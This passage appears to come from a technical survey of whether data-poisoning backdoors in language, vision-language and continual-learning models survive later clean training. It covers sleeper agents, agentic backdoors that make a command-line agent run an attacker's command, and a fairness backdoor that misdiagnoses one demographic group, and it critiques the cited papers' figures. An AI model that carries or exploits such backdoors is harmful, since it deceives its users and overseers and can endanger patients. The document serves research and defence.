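
All these attackers had direct access to the finished model. Others might only be able to put text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by training it on much smaller sets of examples, which are usually clean.

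Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four attacks persisted through this clean training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, and the third, which had no trigger, biased it towards certain products or false facts. The gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and this attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

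The fourth attack, meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist. This is probably because the clean examples included harmful requests with safe answers, which trained directly against the attacker's behaviour. Those examples did not discourage gibberish. In this study, "persisted" means only that the model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters learn a backdoor that triggers gibberish output. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They were spread throughout pretraining, so the result shows how little poison an attacker needs, but not how long a backdoor survives.

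Other experiments in the same work measured survival. The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training on clean text. In one run, they poisoned five batches near the end of pretraining. Over the remaining thousand or so clean steps, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as many steps as the one before. The learning rate was the lowest in Pythia's schedule, which probably helped the backdoor survive, since high rates quickly erased backdoors in image classifiers.

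How the attacker mixed poisoned and clean text also affected how quickly the backdoors faded. Three backdoors all began near 100% but declined at different speeds, and one that dropped faster than another at first was higher after 3,000 steps. If researchers measure survival only once, the timing can therefore change which backdoor ranks higher.

Fine-tuning weakened backdoors more. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor early in the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's ASR to nearly zero. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour needed far less data. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the ASR of a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated a similar backdoor in Pythia. This targeted training required knowing what the backdoor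 made the model do, but not what triggered it. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether backdoors persist through realistic assistant training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 0.1% poison, then turned them into command-line agents through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model's ASR was 92% after fine-tuning, 91% after DPO and 93% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 13%, 14% and 11%.

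A prompt counts as a success here if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. A final rate of 92.7% is possible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt, so these figures are not comparable with those for P-Trojan. Hu and colleagues also tested unpoisoned models, a control that Cui and colleagues left out, and those models never produced the command. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned models had not learned the conversation format, so the backdoor hardly showed. The rare string's ASR was already low at the first useful measurement, so its low results do not mean that it faded faster.

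### Does survival increase with model size?

In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the file path, the final attack success rate (ASR) rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models grew. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had also found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour.

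Other results suggest that smaller models retain more of the effect of poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned web discussions to make models prefer one product or organisation over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This bias had no trigger, so it may fade differently from a backdoor. But Cui and colleagues' backdoor, which used an ordinary trigger, also lasted longest in their smallest model. Zhan and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

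Differences in the clean training used may explain part of the disagreement. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a partial replication of the sleeper-agent experiments on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training the models to talk like a pirate mostly removed the backdoor, even where standard training on helpful and harmless answers had mostly failed. A later update can also weaken or change a backdoor without removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into agents with 8 billion parameters. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while some of the others survived only in part or began to produce the second backdoor's action.

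## A multimodal model updated with adapters and replay

A multimodal model takes an image and a question about it and answers in words. A hospital might use one to classify skin lesions and fine-tune it as new kinds of images come in. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, describe a persistent fairness backdoor attack (PFBA), which makes such a model fail for only one demographic group. When the trigger is present, the model is meant to misdiagnose women, for example, but still diagnose men correctly. The attacker trains and publishes the model and knows what field its users work in, but has no access to their later data.

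### Measuring the gap between groups

Luo and Shu measure the trigger's effect by the difference in accuracy between the two groups on triggered inputs:

$$\text{gap} = |A_{other} - A_{target}|$$

In the main experiment, the model at release correctly classified 60.5% of triggered images from men and 11.3% of those from women, a gap of 49.2 points. Unlike ASR, this gap shrinks if accuracy for women recovers or if accuracy for men falls.

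Two earlier attacks had the same aim. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) attacks image classifiers, and *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) attacks text classifiers. Both add the trigger to some samples from the targeted group and change their labels. This alone makes the trigger work on everyone, so they also add it to samples from the other group, with correct labels. In one *BadFair* experiment, this extra step lowered the ASR for the targeted group from 97.6% to 79.5%, so *BadFair* also optimises the trigger. Both attacks assume that the owner trains the model once.

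### Three losses on the internal representations

PFBA starts from the same combination of changed and correct labels. Luo and Shu argue that labels control only the model's output, and that later training easily disturbs a distinction made there. They therefore add three losses that act on an intermediate layer. Let $h$ be the layer's representation of an input without the trigger and $h'$ its representation of the same input with the trigger. With women as the targeted group, the losses are

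$$L_{anchor} = 1-\cos(h,h') \quad \text{for men}$$

$$L_{repel} = \max(0,\,\cos(h,h')) \quad \text{for women}$$

$$L_{cluster} = 1-\cos(h',\mu) \quad \text{for women}$$

each averaged over the inputs. Here $\mu$ is the average representation of the triggered inputs from women in the current batch. A cosine of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

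If the trigger leaves the cosine at 0.9, an image from a man adds only 0.1 to the anchoring loss, while an image from a woman adds 0.9 to the repelling loss. Training therefore keeps the men's representations in place and moves the women's away from the region that leads to correct answers. The clustering loss gathers the displaced representations into a tight group. Luo and Shu expect later training to move such a group together, whereas they expect scattered points to drift apart and the backdoor to disappear.

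### Proxy tasks

As in some other attacks, the attacker also simulates the users' future updates. The attacker collects images from the same field and divides them into proxy tasks, for instance by part of the body. After planting the backdoor on one task, the attacker fine-tunes the model on clean data from the next, freezes the model, and adjusts the trigger until it works again. Finally, the attacker plants the backdoor once more with the final trigger and releases the model. The trigger consists of a faint pattern over the whole image and words added to the question.

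Luo and Shu believe that this process steers the trigger towards features the model needs for every task and so tends to keep. An attacker who owns the model can also choose where to put the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) does this for models that control robots, by finding the modules fine-tuning changes least and training the backdoor only into those.

### Models, images and update methods

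The main dataset was HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). On this dataset, the attacker wanted the model to answer "melanoma" for women. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the attacker wanted it to answer "cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, for men. The three models were DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and LLaVA (7 billion).

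Each experiment consisted of the attacker's training followed by two updates. The setting was domain-incremental, because the task stayed the same while each of the three stages used images of different parts of the body or, for the X-rays, a different view of the chest.

Luo and Shu updated the model with low-rank adapters, using plain LoRA and two versions that limit forgetting. O-LoRA, from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), keeps earlier adapters fixed and trains each new one in directions at right angles to them. SEFE (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) merges each finished adapter into the model, marks the largest 2% of weight changes, and penalises later adapters for altering those weights. It also rewrites some training questions in other formats so that the model does not answer every question in the style of the latest task.

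On a benchmark of eight varied tasks, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on a task fell by an average of 28.6 points after later training with LoRA, 17.4 with O-LoRA and 10.5 with SEFE.

### Results on skin images

The table shows the results for LLaVA on HAM10000. The gaps are in percentage points and the accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Update method | Gap at release | Gap after one update | Gap after two | Women's triggered accuracy at release | Women's triggered accuracy after two |
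|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFBA | LoRA | 49.2 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 11 | 62 |
| PFBA | O-LoRA | 49.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 11 | 65 |
| PFBA | SEFE | 49.2 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 11 | 61 |
| TrojFair | LoRA | 64.3 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 10 | 84 |
| TrojFair | O-LoRA | 64.3 | 14.1 | 9.7 | 10 | 84 |
| TrojFair | SEFE | 64.3 | 21.0 | 10.1 | 10 | 83 |
| BadFair | LoRA | 55.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12 | 86 |
| BadFair | O-LoRA | 55.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 12 | 87 |
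| BadFair | SEFE | 55.7 | 12.8 | 7.3 | 12 | 86 |

PFBA started with the smallest gap and ended with by far the largest, but its backdoor lost much of its effect, mostly in the first update. At release, the trigger lowered accuracy on images from women from 84% to 11%, a loss of 73 points. After two LoRA updates, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 62%, a loss of 34 points, or a little under half of the original damage. The gap shrank less, keeping 63% of its original size, partly because the men's triggered accuracy rose from 60% to 93%.

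The damage from the older attacks fell from about 70 points to 11–13, so PFBA still lasted clearly longer on these images.

Each stage evidently had its own test images. Nearly all the percentages for PFBA and TrojFair fit test sets of 168 images from women and 258 from men at release, 193 and 150 after the first update, and 77 and 133 after the second. The later test images probably show the body parts that the model had just learned. If so, the later results show that the trigger works on new kinds of images, but not how well it still works on the original ones.

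With so few images, the margin of error on the final gap is about 12 points. The differences between LoRA, O-LoRA and SEFE after the second update amount to three images from women and two from men. O-LoRA and SEFE also had little forgetting to prevent, since the task never changed and clean accuracy ended between 95% and 96% with all three methods. A user who downloads a finished model has no earlier adapter to protect, so these methods could not protect old weights until the second update.

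### What the gap hides on chest X-rays

On CheXpert, PFBA's gap fell from 23 points to between 14 and 15, while the gaps of the older attacks fell from over 30 points to between 1 and 8. After two LoRA updates, TrojFair's trigger still lowered accuracy on the X-rays from 57% to 29% for men and from 56% to 35% for women. Its gap was small because the backdoor no longer singled out men. This contradicts Luo and Shu's explanation that the older attacks' final gaps were small because forgetting had erased their backdoors completely.

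PFBA's trigger did less damage to the targeted men, lowering their accuracy from 59% to 48%. Women's accuracy was 54% without the trigger and 63% with it, and this unexplained improvement accounted for much of the gap between the groups. On the X-rays, PFBA therefore preserved discrimination between the groups better, but TrojFair better preserved the trigger's ability to cause errors. The models' clean accuracy was also only about 35% at release.

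### Results that differ between models

On the skin images, DeepSeek-VL's gap in triggered accuracy between men and women grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after two updates. With LoRA, women's triggered accuracy fell from 24% to 4% while men's rose from 36% to 74%, as calculated from the gap, the overall accuracy and the sizes of the test sets. The backdoor had become stronger and more selective. The final model also had a gap of about 10 points on clean images, which an ordinary fairness check might reveal.

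Qwen2.5-VL ended with a gap of only 15 to 17 points, but its backdoor had not faded. By the same calculation, its triggered accuracy after two LoRA updates was 0% for women and 17% for men, compared with an overall clean accuracy of 54%. The anchoring loss was supposed to keep men's results unchanged but did not in this model. Luo and Shu's evidence that the internal structure survives is a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's representations, in which triggered images from men remain mixed with clean ones. Such a plot can miss changes that affect the answer.

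The attack transferred poorly to HIBA, another collection of skin images from a different group of patients. The average gap there was between 5 and 12 points, but without the gap on clean HIBA images for comparison, it is unclear how much of this the trigger caused.

### How much depends on the trigger

Luo and Shu removed parts of PFBA and measured the gap on HAM10000 after two LoRA updates. The gap was 31 points for the full attack, 24 without the three losses on the representations, and 18 without the rehearsal. Both parts seem to help, but the test is too small to establish exactly how much each contributes.

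The kind of trigger mattered more. When a square patch replaced the whole-image pattern, the final gap was 9.5 points, about the same as TrojFair's. With a pattern around the border, it was 11.2. Luo and Shu do not say which visual triggers they gave the older attacks. If those were patches, much of PFBA's advantage might come from its trigger rather than its losses or rehearsal.

The pattern is also a universal adversarial perturbation, and Luo and Shu do not report testing it on an unpoisoned model. Some of the remaining gap might therefore come from the pattern itself rather than from a surviving backdoor.

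### Whether the updates were clean

Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage". Two of the three stages are the users' updates, but the attacker they describe cannot access the users' data. "At each stage" may refer only to the attacker's own training. If it also covers the updates, the attacker replanted the backdoor at each update, and the experiment does not measure persistence.

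The paper does not establish whether the updates contained poisoned data, but the main results for LLaVA look like the effect of clean updates. If each update had included triggered images from women with the label "melanoma", accuracy on such images would probably have stayed near zero instead of recovering to over 60%. The older attacks would not have faded as much either. The growing gap in DeepSeek-VL is harder to explain with clean data and would fit continued poisoning, though the change of test images might also have contributed.

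### Experience replay

Luo and Shu also updated the model with experience replay, using a buffer of 25%, presumably of the earlier data. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) found that even a very small buffer works well against forgetting. With the 25% buffer, the backdoor had an ASR above 98% and a gap of 71 points after two updates. Luo and Shu conclude that replay amplifies the backdoor because it preserves whatever the model learned in the initial stage.

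Luo and Shu do not say whether the replay buffer held poisoned or clean data, which matters for interpreting their result. At the first update, the only earlier data came from the attacker's stage. If the researchers filled the buffer at random from the poisoned version of those data, about 10% of the stored images would have carried the trigger, and replay would have trained the backdoor again. Real users would not have these images, since the attacker publishes only the model. If the buffer was clean, the result would be closer to the language-model experiment in which Cui and colleagues found that replaying clean reviews helped a backdoor survive.

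The size of the effect is also doubtful. The replay comparison gives gaps of 58 to 69 points for the adapter methods, while the main results give 28 to 33 for what is supposedly the same model and data, so the 71 points for replay can't be compared with the main results. Within the replay comparison, replay adds 2 to 13 points. The figures in that comparison are much closer to those for DeepSeek-VL than to those for LLaVA, so the researchers may have mislabelled the model.

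Other figures conflict too. The comparison of the three models lists LLaVA's overall triggered accuracy after one LoRA update as 54%, but the main results list 61% for women and 91% for men, and an overall accuracy cannot be lower than both.

### Two defence tests

At every stage, Luo and Shu tested Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive neurons, and Spectral Signatures, which removes training samples whose internal representations stand out from the rest. The table shows the results after two updates.

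| Defence | ASR for the targeted group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 14.6 |
| Spectral Signatures | 89.6 | 16.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 76.6 | 5.7 |

Neither defence removed the backdoor. Fine-Pruning reduced the gap considerably, but most triggered inputs from the targeted group still produced the attacker's answer. Spectral Signatures can help only if the defender has the poisoned training samples, and someone who downloads a finished model would not have them.

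These test results cannot be for the LLaVA model in the main results. With an ASR of 94.8%, a model gives an answer other than the attacker's for only about 5% of triggered images from women. According to *Comparative analysis of multimodal architectures for effective skin lesion detection*, 1,113 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000 show melanomas, for which the attacker's answer is correct. If the test images had a similar share, accuracy on triggered images from women could be at most about 16%, far below the 61% to 65% in the main results. Without defences, the ASR also rose from 63.7% at release to 94.8% after two updates, which again raises the question of whether those updates were clean.

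*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a newer defence, which identifies the directions in the fine-tuning weight changes that carry the backdoor and removes them. This lowered the ASR of an ordinary backdoor in LLaVA to 0%. In that test, the attacker had changed only the small component that connects the image encoder to the language model. PFBA would be a different test, because its attacker trains the backdoor into the model through LoRA and shapes the representations to resist later changes.

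## Whether methods that prevent forgetting also protect backdoors

Whether a method that prevents forgetting also preserves a backdoor depends on how strongly it limits changes to the weights the backdoor uses, and on how much training on the new data would otherwise change them. This is easiest to calculate for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which explicitly sets how strongly each weight is protected.

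### One weight under EWC

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight $w$, which had the value $w^*$ when the poisoned task ended. The new task would prefer a value of zero, and its loss is $(a/2)w^2$, where $a$ measures how hard the new data push. With the EWC penalty, the total is

$$\frac{a}{2}w^2 + \frac{\lambda F}{2}(w-w^*)^2$$

Training settles where the slope is zero, at $aw + \lambda F(w-w^*) = 0$, which gives

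$$w = w^*\,\frac{\lambda F}{a+\lambda F}$$

With $a=1$, the weight keeps 90% of its value if $\lambda F = 9$, but only 9% if $\lambda F = 0.1$. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real backdoor uses many weights and its ASR need not fall in proportion to any of them.

The fraction of the weight that survives depends only on the ratio of $\lambda F$ to $a$. If $a$ is 0.01 instead of 1, even weak protection of $\lambda F = 0.1$ preserves 91% of the weight. New data may also help preserve the backdoor. If the new task's loss is lowest at $0.8w^*$ instead of zero, plain training leaves the weight at 80% of its original value, and EWC with $\lambda F = 9$ raises this only to 98%. P-Trojan tries to create this situation by aligning the two gradients. Zhan and colleagues found some support for this idea in software agents, where alignment indicated whether clean fine-tuning would tend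 to preserve or erode backdoors of nearly equal strength.

### Importance computed on poisoned data

An owner who does not know about the poison will compute $F$ on the poisoned task's data, including the triggered samples. A weight that matters only for those samples then gets a positive $F$, and EWC protects it. Umer and colleagues had this in mind when they concluded that an attacker can make EWC retain misinformation.

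However, the protection may be weak because $F$ is an average over all samples. Suppose $\lambda F$ would be 9 if every sample carried the trigger, and let $a=1$. At a poison ratio of 5%, $\lambda F$ is 0.45 and the weight keeps 31% of its value. At 1%, $\lambda F$ is 0.09 and the weight keeps 8%.

High confidence lowers $F$ further. In a two-class model that gives the attacker's label probability $p$, the Fisher importance of a weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. EWC therefore protects a backdoor that the model has learned well less than one it has learned poorly, although the well-learned backdoor can also lose more confidence before it fails.

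By this reasoning, EWC should have given almost no direct protection to the backdoor that Zhong and colleagues planted using 60 of 60,000 images. Yet the backdoor survived nine clean tasks. Perhaps the triggered images had unusually large gradients, or the backdoor used weights that clean images also needed. The experiment had no comparison with plain fine-tuning, so EWC may have contributed little to the backdoor's survival.

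### Importance computed on clean data

Someone who downloads a backdoored model can compute $F$ only on clean data. A neuron that responds only to the patch has zero activity on clean images. The gradient for its connection to the "cat" score is this activity multiplied by the error in that score, so the gradient and $F$ for that connection are also zero.

EWC doesn't protect this connection, but it may not need protection. If the neuron is also inactive on the new task's images, their gradient is zero, so $a$ is zero and the weight doesn't change. If $a is small but not zero, the weight changes slowly. With $F=0$, a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 training steps, the weight keeps 99% of its value if $a$ is 0.0001, 37% if $a$ is 0.01, and practically nothing if $a$ is 1.

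A dormant backdoor is most at risk when the new images activate its neurons but the old clean images did not, for example when the new photographs have dark corners. Training can also change the layers beneath these neurons until the patch no longer activates them. Weight decay, a common option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes $a$ slightly positive even when the data do not.

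Some backdoors use weights that the model also needs for ordinary tasks. These weights have a high $F$ on clean data, so EWC protects them whether or not the owner ever had the poisoned samples. The Latent Task Backdoor of Guo and colleagues is designed to exploit this by using neurons with high Fisher importance on clean pictures. Those neurons also changed comparatively little under A-GEM, which has no penalty on weights, so the attack may succeed partly because the new data causes only small updates to them.

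### Distillation

LwF compares the old and new models on the new task's images. Suppose a neuron with activity $x$ adds $wx$ to a score. The new labels pull this contribution towards zero with strength $b$, and distillation pulls it towards its old value, $w^*x$, with strength $\mu$. Both forces are proportional to $x^2$, which cancels out, and the weight settles at

$$w = w^*\,\frac{\mu}{b+\mu}$$

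If training runs long enough, a neuron that the new images activate only slightly therefore keeps the same share of its weight as one they activate strongly. If the new images never activate a neuron, neither force acts on it. Distillation can protect a response to the trigger only through features that the trigger shares with clean images.

In Guo and colleagues' tests with LwF, three ordinary backdoors failed after two or three new tasks despite the distillation. The tests did not include plain fine-tuning for comparison, so the backdoors might have failed sooner without LwF.

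### Replay with a clean or a poisoned buffer

A clean buffer has much the same effect as EWC with importance computed on clean data. It limits changes to weights that matter for old clean samples but does not constrain dormant weights. This fits the results of Cui and colleagues, whose P-Trojan backdoor was closely tied to film reviews. Replaying clean reviews raised its final ASR from 67% to 100%, but clean replay did not preserve a less closely tied trigger on another model.

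Replaying a poisoned buffer trains the backdoor directly, and whether the buffer contains any poison may depend on chance. If an owner stores 100 random samples from a task with a poison ratio of 1%, the chance that at least one carries the trigger is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. At a ratio of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, but storing 1,000 samples would raise it to 63%. A larger buffer protects old skills better, but it is also more likely to contain poison.

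Zhong and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* that generated samples can also contain the trigger. Replaying clean samples does not always protect against poisoning either. *PACOL* (2023) reports that generative replay was more vulnerable than regularization methods to an attack that mislabeled 1% of the training data. That attack used no trigger, so the result concerns damage to ordinary accuracy, not backdoor survival.

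*Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that poisoned replay does more harm in contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related inputs alike and unrelated ones differently. Each replayed poisoned sample changes how the network represents triggered inputs as well as the final label, and the continual learning method then preserves the altered representation.

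An attacker may also have access to the replay buffer itself. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin et al. (2026) consider an attacker who can edit the stored samples of a network intrusion detection system. The attacker changes the packet timing in some stored records and labels them harmless, so the system learns to ignore real attacks with the same timing. The owner rebuilds the buffer after each stage and the attacker poisons it again, so later updates are affected too. This attack would not be possible without the replay buffer.

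In the same work's clean results, regularization again preserved little accuracy in the class-incremental setting. After four stages, accuracy was 0.5% with plain training, 3% with EWC, 7% with LwF and 99.5% with a replay buffer that held 1% of each class.

### Freezing and adapters

Freezing a weight is equivalent to giving it an infinite EWC penalty, so $w$ stays at $w^*$. The backdoor can still fail if the trainable layers stop passing on its signal.

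An adapter such as LoRA freezes the original weight $w^*$ and adds a trainable part $v$. The new task's loss is $(a/2)(w^*+v)^2$, which is lowest at $v=-w^*$. The adapter cancels the frozen weight completely if the loss on the new data penalizes that weight and the adapter can represent the change. If the loss does not penalize it, $v$ stays at zero and the backdoor keeps working.

In experiments, backdoors persisted strongly in models with frozen weights. P-Trojan kept an ASR of 100% in a partly frozen language model, though that model learned one of the new tasks badly. Nguyen and colleagues' attack on learners with a frozen image network succeeded more than 90% of the time at a poison ratio of only 0.01%. They did not test the same backdoor in a network whose main weights could change, so it is unknown how much freezing contributed.

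### Backdoors that benefit from clean training

BadGCL, Li and colleagues' attack on graph learners, is designed to make protection against forgetting also preserve the backdoor. After training a clean model on the first task, the attacker searches for a small group of extra nodes to use as the trigger, favouring one whose gradient varies together with the clean task's gradient and whose effect stays stable as information passes from node to node. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on the poisoned data.

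The theory behind the attack starts from the gap between the backdoor's loss and the clean loss on the first task:

$$L_b(\theta) = L_{clean}(\theta) + \Phi(\theta)$$

A method that prevents forgetting keeps $L_{clean}$ low. If the gap $\Phi$ also stays small, the backdoor's loss must stay low too. For example, if the clean loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the gap stays at 0.05, the backdoor's loss is only 0.20. Keeping the gap small is difficult, however. The paper's bound on the gap's growth depends on the total movement of the weights, which may be large after 20 or 35 tasks, particularly under replay.

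The experiments apply the same attacks to several learners. The table gives task-incremental results for two graph datasets, CoraFull and Reddit. PDGNNs and CaT use replay, and SSRM uses regularization. Forgetting is the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks in an unattacked model, in percentage points. The other columns give the final attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Data | Learner | Forgetting | Latent Task Backdoor | P-Trojan | BadGCL |
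|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | CaT | 0.6 | 85 | 91 | 97 |
| CoraFull | PDGNNs | 0.8 | 83 | 89 | 99 |
| CoraFull | SSRM | 3.0 | 78 | 85 | 98 |
| Reddit | CaT | 0.2 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| Reddit | PDGNNs | 1.1 | 82 | 89 | 98 |
| Reddit | SSRM | 2.6 | 80 | 88 | 97 |

For the Latent Task Backdoor and P-Trojan, both adapted to graphs, the learner that forgot most also kept the least of the backdoor. This would be expected if preventing forgetting also protected backdoors. But the differences are small, and the three learners differ in more than how much they forget. BadGCL does not follow the same order on CoraFull.

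Differences between attacks were much larger in the class-incremental setting. On CoraFull with PDGNNs, the final ASR was 3% for the Latent Task Backdoor, 68% for P-Trojan and 99% for BadGCL. The method was the same in all three cases, so it alone did not determine whether the backdoor survived. Clean accuracy followed the same order, at 39%, 59% and 78%, so part of the difference in ASR reflects how much each attack damaged the model. When Li and colleagues removed the term that ties the two gradients together, BadGCL persisted poorly, which supports their explanation.

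When the first task returned as the 5th, 10th or 15th of 20 tasks, the ASR rose each time. If the returning data were clean, this resembles the effect of clean film reviews on P-Trojan. The paper calls the return benign but also describes the returning task as "poisoned". Any triggered nodes in the data would explain the rise even if clean training had no effect.

### An attack on synaptic intelligence

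Synaptic intelligence (SI) measures how important each weight is during training, so an attacker who influences the training data can also influence which weights SI protects. In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh (2026) designed an attack of this kind on connected devices, such as industrial sensors, that send data to a shared anomaly detector.

The attacker controls a few devices and wants the detector to accept anomalous data as normal. A small network, the trigger generator, adds a trigger to normal data. The generator learns to make the triggered data produce nearly the same pattern of weight importance as clean normal data. The detector then trains on the triggered data, labeled "normal". At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to anomalous data.

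Suppose normal data depend mainly on a weight with $\lambda F = 9$, and an ordinary trigger would depend on another weight with $\lambda F = 0.1$. If the generator shifts the trigger's effect to the first weight, the share of the effect that survives a new task rises from 9% to 90% in the earlier illustration. SI would protect the backdoor because it already protects that weight for normal data.

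Salish and Kuniyilh tested the attack on about a million records of network traffic. The clean detector had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. When 20% of the normal training data carried the trigger, F1 on clean data was 0.93 in the results table but 0.91 in the text. When 5% carried it, the score was 0.87, so more poisoned data unexpectedly reduced performance on clean data less.

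Salish and Kuniyilh report an F1 score of about 0.7 on triggered data at the 20% ratio, which they count as success. They don't report an attack success rate. If the F1 score covers only triggered anomalies, the model gave the scored label to about 54% of them. The attack then worked on roughly half of them, either 54% (if the scored label was the attacker's) or 46% (if it was the true label).

The paper does not show whether the backdoor persists. It uses "class" and "task" interchangeably, so the anomalous data may count as a later task, but it reports no success rate before and after a clean update. It also does not compare SI with plain training. Its claim that continual learning amplifies backdoors in connected devices is based on how the methods work and was not tested experimentally.

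### When EWC suppresses the backdoor

EWC pulls a model towards the weights it had when the penalty was set, so if those weights are clean, it resists a new backdoor. This resistance affects attackers who use EWC to preserve a model's ordinary behaviour while they implant a backdoor. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) describes experiments that use EWC in this way, and *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that combines EWC with distillation.

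Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the False Trade-off*, studied where this goes wrong in Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes images from text. Their attacker changes the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, so that a prompt with the trigger produces a chosen concept. Leaving out the constants that balance the first two terms, the attacker minimises

$$L = L_b + L_{clean} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

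$L_b$ falls as the encoding of a triggered prompt approaches that of the target concept. $L_{clean}$ keeps clean prompts close to their original encodings. $\theta^*$ are the clean model's weights, and $F$ comes from clean prompts.

The one-weight formula also applies in reverse. If the backdoor requires a weight to change by $u_b$ and pulls towards that change with strength 1, the weight changes by $u_b/(1+\lambda F)$. This is 10% of the required change when $\lambda F = 9$ and 91% when $\lambda F = 0.1$.

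As a remedy, Lu and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during training. They raise it when the loss on clean prompts is large compared with the backdoor's loss, and lower it in the opposite case. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, on the standard model and on two versions fine-tuned with LoRA, one for anime and one for realistic photographs.

| Attacker's training | Standard model, three triggers | Anime | Realistic |
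|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor loss only | 97–99 | 100 | 100 |
| Distillation | 97–99 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed EWC | 97–99 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive EWC | 98–99 | 100 | 100 |

On the standard model, a triggered prompt counted as a success if its encoding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the target, but on the specialised models it needed 0.995. An ASR of 0% on the specialised models therefore does not mean that the trigger had no effect. However, sample pictures from the anime model lacked the target concept.

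The comparison also does not isolate the effect of EWC. The version with only the backdoor loss lacks both the EWC penalty and $L_{clean}$, and it ruined the specialised models' response to clean prompts. The adaptive version measures clean behaviour differently from the fixed one. With the published settings, the adaptive $\lambda$ can fall only about 45% below the fixed value, so this change may not explain the whole jump from 0% to 100%.

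The printed formula for $F$ also presumably differs from the actual calculation, because it would make every $F_i$ zero. It uses the gradient of the difference between the clean model and a copy of itself, at the point where the two are identical. The difference is at its minimum there, so every gradient would be zero.

Lu and colleagues report that raising a fixed $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty towards clean weights, quickly destroyed the ASR of their subtlest trigger on the standard model. This trigger replaces letters with lookalike characters. The result is good evidence that a strong penalty can block a weak backdoor, but it does not show whether backdoors persist, because the attacker applied the penalty before release and no clean updates followed.

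### The results side by side

The table puts these studies next to earlier ones. The last column shows whether the researchers ran the same attack without the method.

| Method | Study | What the attacker controls | When the poison entered | Final ASR (%) | Control without the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Zhong and colleagues | 0.1% of one task's data | First of 10 tasks | Not given; 14.5% accuracy on triggered images | No |
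| EWC | Guo and colleagues, latent attack | Training on one task | First of 5 or 10 tasks | 85–93 | No |
| SI | Salish and Kuniyilh | Data from some devices | During training | Roughly 50, inferred from F1 | No |
| LwF | Guo and colleagues, BadNets | Part of one task's data | First of 5 tasks | 75, averaged over tasks | No |
| Generative replay | Umer and Polikar, SVHN | 1% of one task's data | Last of 5 tasks | 98 | No |
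| Replay on graphs | Li and colleagues, BadGCL | Training on one task | First of 20 to 35 tasks | 95–100 | Not in the main results |
| Clean replay | Cui and colleagues | Model before release | Before release | 100 | Yes, 67% |
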